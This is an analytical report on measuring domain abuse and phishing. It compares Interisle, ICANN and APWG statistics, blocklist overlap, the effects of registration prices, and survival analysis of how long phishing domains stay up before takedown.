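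Some batch registrations are harmless, though registrars have an interest in stressing those cases. OSIR's *ICANN: 56% of Abusive Domains Are Registered in Batches* (2026), a post by a registrar that sells automated registration to software developers and AI agents, gives the example of an agency buying forty variations of a client's brand in one afternoon. A script or an AI agent could make that purchase, and so could a criminal's script. Batch registration therefore doesn't show that anyone used AI, and the researchers cite work from 2010 that already clustered new domains to find those linked to known bad ones.

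Interisle uses a much looser definition of bulk registration. It counts any run of at least ten listed domains sold by one registrar with no more than ten minutes between one sale and the next. By this rule, 88 percent of the malicious domains were bulk purchases. Dynadot alone sold over a million listed domains in the year, or about two a minute, so on timing alone nearly all of its malicious sales would form a single batch. Interisle says it checks large sets for similar names and shared name servers, and it evidently splits them, since the largest set it reports has 10,848 domains. But it has no data on owners and cannot confirm that each set had a single buyer. The 88 percent is not comparable with the ICANN team's percentages.

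### Two for every three, or 80 percent

When one domain in a batch appears on a blocklist, the others become suspect. Cheadle and colleagues used this to estimate how many domains the lists miss. They started with 102,000 batch-registered domains listed for phishing, malware or the control of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). For 23,000 of these, another domain in the same batch was already on a list, so an analyst with instant access to registration data could have raised the alarm sooner. The batches of the remaining 79,000 contained 289,000 more domains, made up of the 23,000 and another 266,000 that had not appeared on any list by the end of May 2025.

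The researchers describe the 289,000 as an 80 percent increase in listed domains, then restate this as two additional domains for every three, which is why people quote both figures. The restatement rounds down, since an 80 percent increase is 2.4 additional domains for every three.

The lower figure suits Interisle's purpose better, because the 80 percent includes the 23,000 domains that blocklists later caught, and Interisle had already added late listings in a separate step. An 80 percent increase implies a starting total of about 361,000 domains, or 384,000 with the 23,000 added. The 266,000 that stayed off the lists are 69 percent of 384,000, close to two for every three. This calculation depends on the 80 percent figure being right, but the percentages that the paper gives for each type of abuse imply at most 244,000 listed phishing, malware and botnet domains. On that total, the unlisted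 domains would outnumber the listed ones.

The ratio is harder to defend when applied to every blocklisted domain. The ICANN team excluded spam when calculating it, but Interisle's total consists largely of domains that blocklists label as spam or do not label at all. Criminals may register those domains in larger batches, which would raise the ratio, or blocklists may include more of each batch, which would lower it. Some of the 266,000 may also have been blocklisted as spam, so Interisle may have already counted them. The ICANN team allowed between two and five months for a domain to be listed. Some of the domains it counted as unlisted will have been listed since, so Interisle's projection may count them twice.

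Interisle ran its own test with its own lists, which avoids the problem with spam. It searched small top-level domains for unlisted domains that shared a registrar, hosting and naming pattern with a listed one and were created at a similar time, then checked the records by hand. It found 38 percent more domains than the lists had in .pink, 41 percent more in .loan and 63 percent more in .gift. Interisle had picked .pink and .loan because of their unusual growth, much of which came from one criminal hosting operation, and .gift had only 528 listed domains.

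ICANN's researchers published another estimate in October 2026, based on domains that appeared on lists during one week of September 2025. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* reports that the five-second method found 2.32 unlisted domains for each listed one. Many of the unlisted domains came from one campaign that registered random six-character names, sometimes over 6,000 in a burst. Without that campaign, the ratio was 1.54 for commercial lists and 0.99 for free ones. The table applies each ratio to Interisle's count of 10.1 million.

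| Source of the ratio | Unlisted per 100 listed | Total | Share of 2025 registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interisle, .pink | 38 | 13.9 million | 16% |
| Interisle, .gift | 63 | 16.5 million | 19% |
| ICANN team, 2025, "two for three" | 67 | 16.8 million | 20% |
| ICANN team, 2025, "80 percent" | 80 | 18.2 million | 21% |
| ICANN team, 2026, free lists, without the campaign | 99 | 20.1 million | 24% |
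| ICANN team, 2026, commercial lists, without the campaign | 154 | 25.7 million | 30% |
| ICANN team, 2026, all domains | 232 | 33.5 million | 39% |

Twenty percent is a plausible figure near the low end of a wide range. The larger ratios are less reliable here because they cover one week and count domains that were merely not listed yet. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* also notes that a domain's association with a listed one does not establish that it is malicious.

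Batches give little early warning about individual sites. In the October study, the researchers could have flagged only 4.6 percent of the domains before a blocklist did, mainly because many registries sent ICANN their registration data once a week. They calculated that data only 30 minutes old would raise the share to 10 percent.

### What a blocklist entry proves

In a blog post of 10 August 2026, three of the batch study's four authors objected to how Interisle presented its results. The policy consultant Andrew Campling summarises the post in CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*. The researchers argue that any such estimate depends on the definition of abuse, the standard of evidence and the method, and warn against treating every listed domain as a confirmed case of DNS abuse. ICANN's contracts limit that term to malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (which diverts people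 from a genuine address to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. The researchers want analysts to report fraud, scams and other spam separately. They also say that Interisle refers to ICANN's methods without explaining well enough where it departed from them. Campling accepts that these points affect what anyone can claim about confirmed abuse, but thinks they leave the broader worry about criminal buyers unresolved.

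In the ICANN team's data, the count of malicious domains depends heavily on whether spam is included. Of the 16.6 million domains in its batch study, about 1.5 million, or 9 percent, were on some list by the end of May 2025, which is close to Interisle's 10 percent. Without spam, the total falls to at most 244,000, or 1.5 percent. The two groups broadly agree on how many new domains are listed but disagree about what a listing means.

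Christian Dawson, executive director of the i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, raises a related objection in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*. He argues that a blocklist entry is not sufficient evidence for suspending a domain. An email provider can block a domain on moderate suspicion because it can easily undo a mistake. But a suspension takes down every website, mailbox and service on the domain, so a registrar should first have evidence that the buyer is a criminal and that suspension is proportionate. Dawson adds that one domain may serve thousands of innocent users of a subdomain service, and that using more blocklists produces more listings but not necessarily a more accurate count.

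Greg Aaron, an Interisle partner who co-wrote the reply, says the report never called for automatic suspension. It counted domains that criminals had apparently registered for themselves, which a registrar can suspend without harming anybody else. He argues that blocklists understate abuse because each provider sees only part of the internet and the lists overlap little. He also says that domains labelled as spam often lead to phishing or malware, and that ICANN's definition of abuse leaves out investment scams that have cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars. He prefers prevention to faster takedowns because criminals buy more domains.

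Both sides have interests in the outcome. The i2Coalition's members would bear the cost of stricter rules. Interisle's sponsors include Spamhaus and SURBL, which supply most of its listings and benefit when people take blocklists seriously. Interisle says its sponsors did not influence its findings.

Dawson is right that registrars should not suspend a domain only because it is listed, but that does not make the count of listed domains wrong. His point about subdomain services can't change the total much either, because few of the 8.5 million domains created in 2025 are likely to host one. For measuring fraud, Aaron's argument about the definition is stronger. In the ReDence deployment, only 23 percent of the confirmed scam sites were phishing for credentials, so ICANN's contractual definition would leave out most of that kind of fraud.

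Interisle's wider count has the opposite fault, because it includes domains that may have nothing to do with fraud. Manually checking a few thousand randomly chosen domains would show how many had hosted a scam, but Interisle does not report such a check, and it would be difficult to do months later, when most of the sites have gone. A contributor to ICANN's At-Large mailing list (2026) notes that blocklists would need to share more than domain names before anyone could verify the type of abuse.

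The standard of evidence may soon matter in practice. A draft policy from GNSO (2026), the ICANN body that develops rules for gTLDs, would require registrars to investigate a customer's other domains once they find one used for DNS abuse. Commenters have asked for a higher standard of evidence for acting against those domains than for investigating them.

### Price, bundled services and automated registration

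*INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study of maliciously registered domains, looked at why criminals favour some registrars and domain endings over others. According to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), the researchers compared about 14,500 phishing domains with 15,400 harmless ones and recorded 73 features of the services that sold them. The phishing domains cost US$4.71 on average and the harmless ones US$8.62. The researchers then used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

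| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated change in malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Price lower by one dollar | 49% more |
| Free bundled services, such as web hosting | 88% more |
| Registration or account creation by API | 401% more |
| Identity checks and other restrictions on buyers | 63% fewer |

An API lets a customer's software place orders without anyone using the registrar's website. An increase of 401 percent means about five times as many malicious domains. How quickly registrars suspended domains made little difference, perhaps because phishing often succeeds within hours.

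ICANN cautions that these numbers are correlations and that no single feature determines abuse. The researchers knew what each registrar offered but not what each buyer used, so a phisher at a registrar with an API may still have registered domains by hand. Identity checks have mixed results. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require them, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. The study covered only phishing, so the results may not hold for the spam domains that make up much of Interisle's total.

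Even with these cautions, the price result shows that a small discount could look like a wave of AI-enabled fraud. In the earlier example of a registry that halved its prices, scam sites rose from 1,000 to 1,500, and those built with AI from 200 to 300, with no change in scammers' habits. If the 49 percent applies to each dollar and sites rise in line with registrations, a one-dollar cut would produce roughly that increase, and a two-dollar cut would more than double both numbers.

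Some of the new registrations would probably come from other endings. According to slides from RIPE 90, a meeting of network operators, the regression measured the concentration of phishing at each combination of registrar and ending. It is better evidence of where criminals buy domains than of how many they buy. If criminals only switched to the discounted ending, the count for that ending would jump, but the count across all endings would stay the same. Cheap names might also lead criminals to use more domains for each scam, which would raise every count without adding victims.

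In November and December 2025, GMO Internet Group, a Japanese registrar, put .bond domains on sale for ¥114 (about US$0.75) and registered more than a million of them. According to Interisle, almost all of the names were meaningless, software-generated strings. Blocklists began adding them faster in late March 2026, about four months after the sale. An analyst who dated the domains by when they were blocklisted would have seen a surge that spring and might have looked to AI products released then for the cause. The sale does not prove that the low price led to more crime, because Interisle does not know who the buyers were or whether they would otherwise have bought different domains.

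Rapid growth does not always bring a high rate of abuse. The .xyz ending nearly doubled in size in 2025, from 4.4 million to 8.7 million domains, yet only 3.8 percent of its new registrations appeared on blocklists. Verisign, which operates .com, also ran a discount programme that year, and some registrars sold .com names for less than half the usual wholesale price of US$10.26. Of new .com domains, 4.9 percent appeared on blocklists, far below the rate for .top. These cases suggest that screening and the final price matter as well as the size of the discount, but Interisle could not tell how .xyz kept its rate low while growing.

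To separate the effect of prices from the effect of AI, researchers would need to know what buyers paid at each registrar over time. Public price lists give only part of this history because registries often offer registrars private discounts and rebates, and some registrars give bulk buyers special prices.

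## Phishing totals that disagree

Prices affect how many domains criminals buy, and blocklists affect how many of those domains a researcher sees. A change in how one list works can therefore look like a change in crime. This happened in February 2024, when the number of domains in ICANN's monthly abuse reports rose sharply.

### The surge of February 2024

ICANN compiled the reports with its Domain Abuse Activity Reporting (DAAR) system. A contractor, CyberToolBelt, collected the names in the zone files, compared them with lists from six blocklist providers and produced a file of monthly totals. The providers were Spamhaus, SURBL, PhishTank, Malware Patrol, Abuse.ch and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. These steps were automatic, but ICANN's researchers checked each report for anomalies before publishing it.

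Hernandez Ganan, Lloyd and Tajalizadehkhoob (2024), in *Updates on ICANN’s Domain Abuse Activity Monthly Reports*, attribute part of the surge to a natural rise in reported domains. The rest came from a decision at Spamhaus to keep a group of domains on its list for longer. Spamhaus had noticed criminals reusing these domains for malicious DNS servers and wanted its customers to go on blocking them.

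The decision affected ICANN's totals because DAAR counted everything on a list, including old entries. Suppose a provider adds 1,000 domains a day and removes each one after 30 days. Its list settles at 30,000 domains. If it starts keeping domains for 90 days, the list grows by 1,000 a day for the next 60 days, because nothing leaves it, and then settles at 90,000. The list has tripled even though criminals are registering domains at the same rate.

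Spamhaus made its change in late 2023, so ICANN's totals should have begun to climb gradually then. But the way Spamhaus implemented it did not fit the way CyberToolBelt collected the data, so CyberToolBelt received all the retained domains in one batch in February. The mismatch probably made the problem easier to catch, because a sudden spike is more suspicious than a gradual climb, which could easily have been mistaken for real growth in abuse.

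The researchers do not estimate how much of the rise was natural, so the surge does not show how much abuse grew. ICANN said it would issue new versions of the January and February reports and keep the old ones on its website.

ICANN published its explanation in October, eight months after the surge. Blocklist providers do not store detailed records for long, and some update their lists every 15 minutes, so the researchers had to compare ICANN's own copies with the contractor's and the providers'. Most customers use a blocklist to filter traffic and do not care how long entries stay on it, so providers have little reason to announce when that changes. Hernandez Ganan and colleagues advise anyone who measures abuse with blocklists to track the average lifetime of entries and set alerts for unusual growth in the files.

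Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting only the domains that lists add in each period, as Interisle does. ICANN's newer system, Domain Metrica, still counts the domains on its lists on a given day, excluding those that have left the zone file. Interisle objects that this gives more weight to lists that keep domains longer and makes abuse look steadier than it is. But counts of new cases also rise when phishing detection improves.

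### Up 56 percent or down 4 percent

*Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026), a page on Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center website, reports that phishing attacks rose 56 percent in a year and about 500 percent in four years. According to Domain Brief, the latest year ran from September 2025 to August 2026.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 1,069,681 phishing attacks between April and June, up 10 percent from 971,181 in the previous quarter. But APWG's total for the first half of 2026 was 4 percent lower than for the first half of 2025, and its second-quarter total was about 16 percent below the 1.28 million attacks that APWG (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2023.

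Much of that 2023 peak came from April, when APWG counted 597,789 attacks. That leaves an average of about 341,000 a month for May and June. The monthly average was about 313,000 in 2024, based on the annual total from APWG (2026), and about 323,000 in both 2025 and the first five months of 2026. Apart from occasional spikes, APWG's count has been flat for about three years, while Interisle's has multiplied.

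Interisle also publishes quarterly figures, which run one month behind APWG's. The table sets each one beside the nearest APWG quarter.

| Interisle's quarter | Phishing reports collected by Interisle | APWG's quarter | Attacks counted by APWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2025 | 958,855 | Jan–Mar 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| May–Jul 2025 | 1,917,635 | Apr–Jun 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 2,016,654 | Jul–Sep 2025 | 892,494 |
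| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 1,861,264 | Oct–Dec 2025 | 853,244 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 1,536,540 | Jan–Mar 2026 | 971,181 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 2,198,814 | Apr–Jun 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The number of phishing reports Interisle counted doubled in the May to July 2025 quarter, while APWG's count rose 13 percent. Interisle's count has since moved between 1.5 and 2.2 million without a clear trend. Interisle also merges reports into attacks, and the number of attacks doubled in the May to July quarter too, from 661,783 to about 1.35 million.

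Interisle's annual growth figure depends on where this jump falls in the years being compared. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* reports 4,251,720 attacks in the year to April 2026, 117 percent more than the 1,963,390 of the year before. The jump falls exactly between those two years. The 56 percent figure compares years that end four months later, so its earlier year already includes four months at the higher level.

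Comparing two periods that both came after the jump is a fairer test of recent growth. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 1,450,117 attacks between May and July 2026, 7 percent more than in the same months of 2025. APWG's count for the nearest quarter fell 5 percent from a year earlier. The two series still disagree, but by about 12 percentage points instead of 60. Only this quarter allows such a comparison so far, so the 7 percent could easily change.

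Interisle's tables show the jump but not its cause. Criminals may have built twice as many phishing sites that spring, but then APWG's members would probably have seen more of them too. Alternatively, one of Interisle's suppliers may have started finding or labelling more phishing.

Interisle's earlier figures are also uneven. Interisle reported growth of nearly 70 percent in the year to April 2021 and 61 percent in the following year. In the year to April 2024, attacks rose by only about 50,000, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies*, which is less than 5 percent because the annual total had already passed 1.1 million. An official who saw only one of these reports could conclude that phishing was growing rapidly or that it had levelled off, depending on which one.

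A third series, from the internet filtering company Zscaler, is falling. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that the phishing activity Zscaler saw declined by roughly 20 percent in both 2024 and 2025, from more than 2 billion hits in 2023. Zscaler's researchers argue that phishers now send fewer, better-targeted messages, so the volume of blocked email no longer shows how much risk people face. The number of hits also differs from the number of phishing sites, because one site that a million people try to visit can produce a million hits, and a site that nobody visits produces none.

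### What each series counts

APWG collects phishing emails forwarded by its members and the public, and phishing addresses that members submit to a shared database. Its main measure is the number of unique phishing sites, which it also calls attacks. A phisher may send thousands of people slightly different links to the same page, so APWG reduces these links to their common base and counts them as one site.

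APWG's data is one of the blocklists that Interisle combines. Interisle publishes several measures of phishing, which grew at different rates.

| Interisle's measure | Year to April 2025 | Year to April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports collected | 3,916,242 | 7,332,093 | +87% |
| Attacks | 1,963,390 | 4,251,720 | +117% |
| Unique domains | 1,542,922 | 3,103,438 | +101% |
| Maliciously registered domains | 1,192,794 | 2,295,824 | +92% |
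| Brands imitated | 2,694 | 3,375 | +25% |

The annual totals from APWG and Interisle are similar largely by coincidence. APWG's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3.88 million attacks, and Interisle counted 4.25 million in the year to April 2026. Interisle found about 1.4 attacks for each phishing domain, but the APWG data it used for 2025 covered only 207,812 domains, or one for every 19 attacks in APWG's own total. This is partly because Interisle takes only the entries that APWG marks as high-confidence. One domain can also host many phishing sites, especially on a free hosting platform, and these count as many attacks but only one domain.

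The small number of APWG domains also explains how APWG can supply Interisle and still show a different trend. According to Interisle's *Research Methodology*, three of its sources, APWG, PhishTank and OpenPhish, list only phishing. Together they listed at most 403,321 domains in 2025. Interisle counted 3.1 million phishing domains in the year to April 2026. Although the two periods differ by four months, nearly nine in ten of those domains must have come from other lists. In practice these are Spamhaus and SURBL, which cover several kinds of abuse and tag some of their domains as phishing. Interisle's phishing trend therefore mostly reflects how these two companies find and tag domains.

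Spamhaus and SURBL leave many of the domains they list unlabelled, and Interisle counts these in its overall total but not as phishing. If either company labelled more of them as phishing, the phishing count would rise and the overall total would stay the same. In the latest study, attacks of all kinds rose by 17 percent and phishing by 56 percent. Either faster growth in phishing or more thorough labelling could produce that pattern.

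APWG and Interisle also have close ties. APWG helps to sponsor Interisle's study, and Greg Aaron, the Interisle partner who defended its count of malicious registrations, analyses and edits APWG's quarterly report. Both organisations have members or sponsors that sell protection against phishing. But a shared interest in alarming numbers cannot explain why APWG's figures have been flat while Interisle's have risen sharply.

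### More sites or better detection

Every count of this kind is the product of two numbers:

*observed count = real sites × share detected*

The observed count of phishing sites equals the number criminals build multiplied by the share the lists detect. If criminals build 20 percent more sites and the lists detect a 30 percent larger share of them, the count rises by 56 percent, because 1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56. Other combinations of changes in the two factors give the same result.

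| Change in real sites | Change in share detected | Change in observed count |
|---|---|---|
| +56% | None | +56% |
| +20% | +30% | +56% |
| None | +56% | +56% |
| −10% | +73% | +56% |

Better detection alone could explain a 56 percent rise only if the lists caught less than 64 percent of sites at the start, because detection can't exceed 100 percent. When Interisle estimated malicious registrations, it assumed that lists miss two domains for every three they catch, which is a detection rate of 60 percent. If that held for phishing, the rate would have to reach 94 percent to explain the whole rise. That is hard to believe, so at least some of the growth would probably be real. If the lists caught only a quarter of sites at the start, better detection could explain the whole rise.

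The choice of sources can greatly change the share of phishing a project detects. The NetBeacon Institute, which also measures domain abuse, uses four sources, while Interisle uses eight. For November 2025, NetBeacon found 28,076 phishing domains and Interisle found 299,369. In CircleID, Christian Dawson of the i2Coalition argues that such gaps arise because the two projects set out to measure different things, and NetBeacon follows ICANN's narrower definition of abuse. That is a fair explanation for their totals for all abuse, where Interisle has almost 40 times as many domains. It explains the phishing gap less well, because ICANN's definition includes phishing. Most of that tenfold gap must come from the source lists themselves. Adding one large list partway through a series could easily create a jump like the one in May 2025.

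AI may also be raising the share of scam sites that are detected. The AI scam detector ReDence found thousands of scam sites that common protection tools had missed. If blocklist providers adopt similar tools, their lists will grow even if criminals build no more sites. A better general-purpose model can help fraudsters write scam pages and help security companies recognise them, so a rise in listings after its release could come from more fraud or better detection.

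Criminals also try to reduce the share of phishing sites that are detected. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), Crane Authentication, a member company that sells brand protection, reports that more phishing sites are now hidden from investigators. Some show the fake login page only to visitors who arrive from a particular search or social media link, and show everyone else a harmless page. A list that relies on automatic visits would miss these sites, so its count could fall while phishing increased.

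Email providers can accidentally reduce the count. APWG relies partly on people forwarding suspicious messages to it, but some mail systems treat the forwarded messages as attacks and block them. One sign of this is that APWG's count of phishing emails with different subject lines fell 56 percent, from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026. The number of attacks, measured by phishing sites, rose 9 percent over the same period. The blocking apparently affected the email count much more than the site count, probably because members also submit site addresses directly.

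The email count then rose to 83,951 in the second quarter. More than half of those emails came in June, when the monthly figure rose from 20,129 to 45,156. Attacks rose by 34 percent in the same month, to 425,808. April and May were no busier than the first quarter, so June accounts for all of the 10 percent quarterly increase that APWG reported. Phishers may have launched a large campaign in June, or mail systems may have started letting more reports through. APWG mentions the blocking problem but does not estimate its effect on either count.

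### What the overlap between lists can reveal

Phishing totals depend heavily on the share of phishing domains detected, so researchers want to estimate that share. One way is to check how often the same domains appear on independent lists. The more two lists overlap, the larger the share each has probably detected.

Interisle says that there is usually only a small overlap between blocklists. The figures it gives for its sources in 2025 support this.

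| Source | Unique domains listed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spamhaus | 9,773,569 |
| SURBL | 6,536,604 |
| APWG | 207,812 |
| Invaluement | 183,107 |
| PhishTank | 100,097 |
| OpenPhish | 95,412 |
| Malware Patrol | 17,042 |
| URLhaus | 11,503 |
| Sum of the eight lists | 16,925,146 |
| Unique domains after removing duplicates | 14,855,456 |

Removing duplicates cuts the sum of the eight lists by only 2.07 million, or 12 percent. Interisle does not publish the overlap between Spamhaus and SURBL, but its totals put it between 1.45 million and 2.07 million domains. The counts for the two lists add up to 16.31 million, which is 1.45 million more than the total after removing duplicates, and all eight lists together contain only 2.07 million duplicates. Spamhaus therefore shared 15 to 21 percent of its domains with SURBL, and SURBL shared 22 to 32 percent of its domains with Spamhaus.

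Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish. For two blocklists, the estimated total is the product of their sizes divided by the number of domains on both. For Spamhaus and SURBL, the formula gives between 31 and 44 million harmful domains, two to three times the number on all eight lists combined.

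The method assumes that being on one list makes a domain neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Blocklists break this assumption because each provider finds domains in its own way. For example, 1,000 scam sites might be promoted half by text message and half by email. List A, which specialises in text messages, might contain 80 percent of the text-message sites but only 10 percent of the email sites, and List B the reverse.

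| | Text-message scams | Email scams | All scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| On list B | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| On both lists | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The formula gives 450 × 450 ÷ 80, or about 2,530 sites, two and a half times the true number. The overlap is small because the lists draw on different sources, but under the formula a small overlap implies a large population of unseen sites.

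Lists can also overlap too much. Suppose instead that 500 of the sites belong to noisy campaigns, which both lists detect 80 percent of the time, and 500 are well hidden, which both detect 10 percent of the time. Each list again has 450 sites, but they now share 325, and the formula gives a total of only about 620. Providers that exchange data create the same error. Spamhaus, for example, now includes the domains that URLhaus lists. The calculation also misses sites that no provider can see, such as those that show the scam only to selected visitors.

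Both errors probably affect the real lists, so the estimate of 31 to 44 million could be too high or too low. It would also cover every kind of domain that Spamhaus and SURBL consider risky, including many unrelated to phishing.

Researchers could reduce the error from specialisation by making a separate estimate for each type of scam. In the first example, the text-message column gives 400 × 50 ÷ 40, which is exactly 500, and so does the email column. Separate estimates require scam-type labels, which real lists mostly lack. Interisle explains that blocklist providers do not tag fraud and scam domains by type, partly because the industry has no agreed categories and because providers process too many domains to classify each one.

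Researchers can test whether growth is real without estimating the total. Interisle already collects each list separately, several times a day, and could publish the growth of each one. If phishing rose by about the same percentage on most lists, including the small ones that specialise in it, the most likely cause would be a real increase. If nearly all of the rise came from Spamhaus or SURBL, the next step would be to ask that company what it had changed, as ICANN's researchers did in 2024.

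## How long phishing domains last before takedown

A count of phishing sites weights a site that ran for an hour the same as one that ran for a month. To estimate harm, or to judge whether registration records could be used to warn victims in time, researchers also need to know when each site opened, when defenders noticed it and when it went offline. Lim and colleagues tried to date all three events for their 690,502 phishing domains.

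### Dating registration and listing

Lim and colleagues counted a domain as detected on the day it appeared on a blocklist. Most of these dates come from APWG's list, which they collected from July 2021 to October 2024. They looked up registration dates through RDAP or the older WHOIS service, which gave dates for 431,011 domains. Archived zone files, certificate logs and passive DNS raised the total to 526,954, or 76 percent. These extra sources record when a domain was first seen, which may be later than its registration, so some delays are longer than the study reports.

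| Phishing domains | Median days from registration to listing | Mean days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.4 | 286.2 |
| Malicious | 16.3 | 206.4 |
| Compromised | 86 | 332.1 |
| Imitating Ozon, a Russian online shop | 1.3 | 42.9 |
| Imitating USPS, the US postal service | 1.4 | 59 |
| Imitating Facebook | 52.5 | 275 |
| Imitating Microsoft | 440.4 | 719 |

The means are much larger than the medians because a minority of domains took years to reach a list. Malicious domains had a median of 16.3 days and a mean of 206.4, so the slower half took about 400 days on average. Because that is longer than a one-year registration and criminals rarely renew, some of these domains probably belonged to legitimate owners.

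The researchers' sorting method makes this likely. They classed a domain as malicious if its name contained a brand, resembled a misspelt brand, contained no English word or was registered in bulk, and as compromised otherwise. The brand test also covered subdomains. If a phisher hacked a bakery's site and created a subdomain named after a bank, the bakery's domain would count as malicious, even though the bakery might have registered it ten years earlier.

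The tests can just as easily count a malicious domain as hacked, since a criminal can pass all four by registering a name made of two ordinary English words. The median compromised domain was 86 days old when a list added it, so more than half of this group would count as malicious under Interisle's 90-day rule. Lim and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for 1,000 of the domains they had classed as malicious. It had no copy of 72.3 percent of them, which is consistent with either throwaway domains or obscure legitimate ones. They found malicious pages at 12.9 percent.

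In the study's comparison of blocklists, phishunt.io appears to have added domains a median of 930.8 days after APWG. But the researchers began collecting phishunt.io's list only on 31 May 2024, almost three years after they began collecting APWG's. If they dated entries from the day they first saw them, a domain that phishunt.io had listed in 2021 would appear to have been added years later than it was.

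### Eleven days or one hour

Lim and colleagues dated removal by the last day a domain appeared in archived zone files, which was on average 11.5 days after listing. Domains with random-looking names lasted 14.8 days, those containing a brand 19.9 days and those with a misspelt brand 23 days.

*INFERMAL*, a study of why criminals prefer certain registrars, measured the same interval and found an average of 61 minutes. The researchers queried each domain 5, 15 and 30 minutes after listing, then at widening intervals for a month. They counted a domain as removed when the DNS stopped recognising it or its registration entry showed that the registrar or registry had put it on hold. They also reported 768 domains to 22 registrars to test whether complaints sped up removal. The reported domains lasted 70 minutes on average, slightly longer than the unreported ones. The researchers suggest that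 registrars may already subscribe to the blocklists, or that other people were reporting the same domains.

Some of the gap between an hour and eleven days comes from the measurement method, since daily zone files cannot time a removal to the minute. A larger problem is which domains each average includes. *INFERMAL* included only domains removed within the month of monitoring, because removal helped distinguish domains registered by criminals from hacked ones. The average therefore left out any phishing domain that a registrar ignored for five weeks.

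The 11.5-day figure almost certainly leaves out domains that outlasted the study too. Lim and colleagues classed a third of their domains as compromised, and the owner of a hacked site normally keeps the domain. Counting those domains up to the end of the study would have raised the average to hundreds of days. A domain's last appearance in a zone file is also not always a takedown. Registries remove expired domains as well as suspended ones, so a phishing domain that nobody ever acted on will still seem to have been taken down about a year after registration.

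### Counting the domains that survive

Suppose a researcher watches ten phishing domains for five days. Registrars suspend four on day 1, two on day 2 and one on day 4, and three are still up when the researcher stops. The researcher can't tell how long those three would have lasted, a problem statisticians call censoring.

The seven suspended domains lasted a total of 12 days, an average of 1.7 days each. The three survivors lasted at least five days each, so the average for all ten is at least 2.7 days. That average would be 10.2 days if each survivor lasted 30 days and 110.7 if each lasted a year, and five days of observation is too short to tell which is right. The median is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how long the survivors last. Six of the ten domains had gone by the end of day 2, so the median lifetime is two days. For the suspended domains alone, it would be one day.

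Real studies are harder to analyze because domains join at different times. Suppose the researcher adds ten more domains near the end and can watch them for only two days. Registrars suspend five on the first day and one on the second, leaving four up. Counting 13 suspensions among all 20 domains suggests that 35 percent survive for five days, but the researcher watched those last four for only two.

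Phishing domains enter and leave observation at different times, as patients do in medical trials. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for such trials, can account for this. For each day, the Kaplan–Meier estimate takes the domains still under observation and calculates the share that survived the day, then multiplies the daily shares together.

| Day of the domain's life | Under observation | Suspended | Survived that day | Survived since day 1 |
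|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 73% | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 30% |

The four late domains count towards days 1 and 2 and then drop out of the calculation, which gives a five-day survival rate of 30 percent. The method works only if researchers stop observing domains for reasons unrelated to how long the domains would have lasted. It fails, for example, if researchers lose track of sites because the owners have started hiding them from investigators.

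Blocklists introduce a second bias. A study that measures a domain's lifetime from when it was blocklisted leaves out domains that registrars suspended before they were listed. This omission makes phishing domains seem to last longer, while leaving out domains that are still active has the opposite effect. *INFERMAL*'s 61-minute figure is open to both errors, so it describes domains that registrars removed after they were blocklisted, not phishing domains in general.

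### What takedown records measure

The average campaign length of 21 hours mentioned earlier comes from *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), in which Adam Oest and colleagues timed victims' visits to phishing pages. Lim and colleagues cite it for the finding that 75 percent of victims arrive before detection. If that still holds, a registrar that suspended every domain as soon as it was listed could protect at most a quarter of victims, and one that suspended domains 11 days after listing would protect very few.

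A takedown depends on how defenders responded as well as what criminals did. In the hypothetical example below, two registrars each sell 1,000 phishing domains in a month. Each site would attract ten victims if it stayed online, spread evenly over its first 20 hours.

| | Registrar A | Registrar B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing domains sold | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Domains suspended | 900, after 6 hours | 300, after 10 days |
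| Victims | 3,700 | 10,000 |

Registrar A has three times as many takedowns as registrar B and about a third as many victims. Registrar B's 300 suspensions protected nobody from the original campaign, although they would stop criminals from reusing the domains. An official who treated takedowns as a measure of crime would investigate A, even though B has more victims. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars, May 1, 2025* (2026) ranks registrars by the number of reported phishing domains. A and B would tie in that ranking if the reports covered every domain.

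By September 2025, registrars and the registry had removed 3,156 of 19,419 listed .pink domains (16.3 percent) and 49 of 528 listed .gift domains (9 percent), according to Interisle. Interisle also found unlisted domains in both endings that apparently belonged to the same criminals, and all of them were still active. Many of the .pink domains belonged to FUNNULL, an organisation that the US government sanctioned on 29 May 2025. Most of its .pink domains continued to work afterwards.

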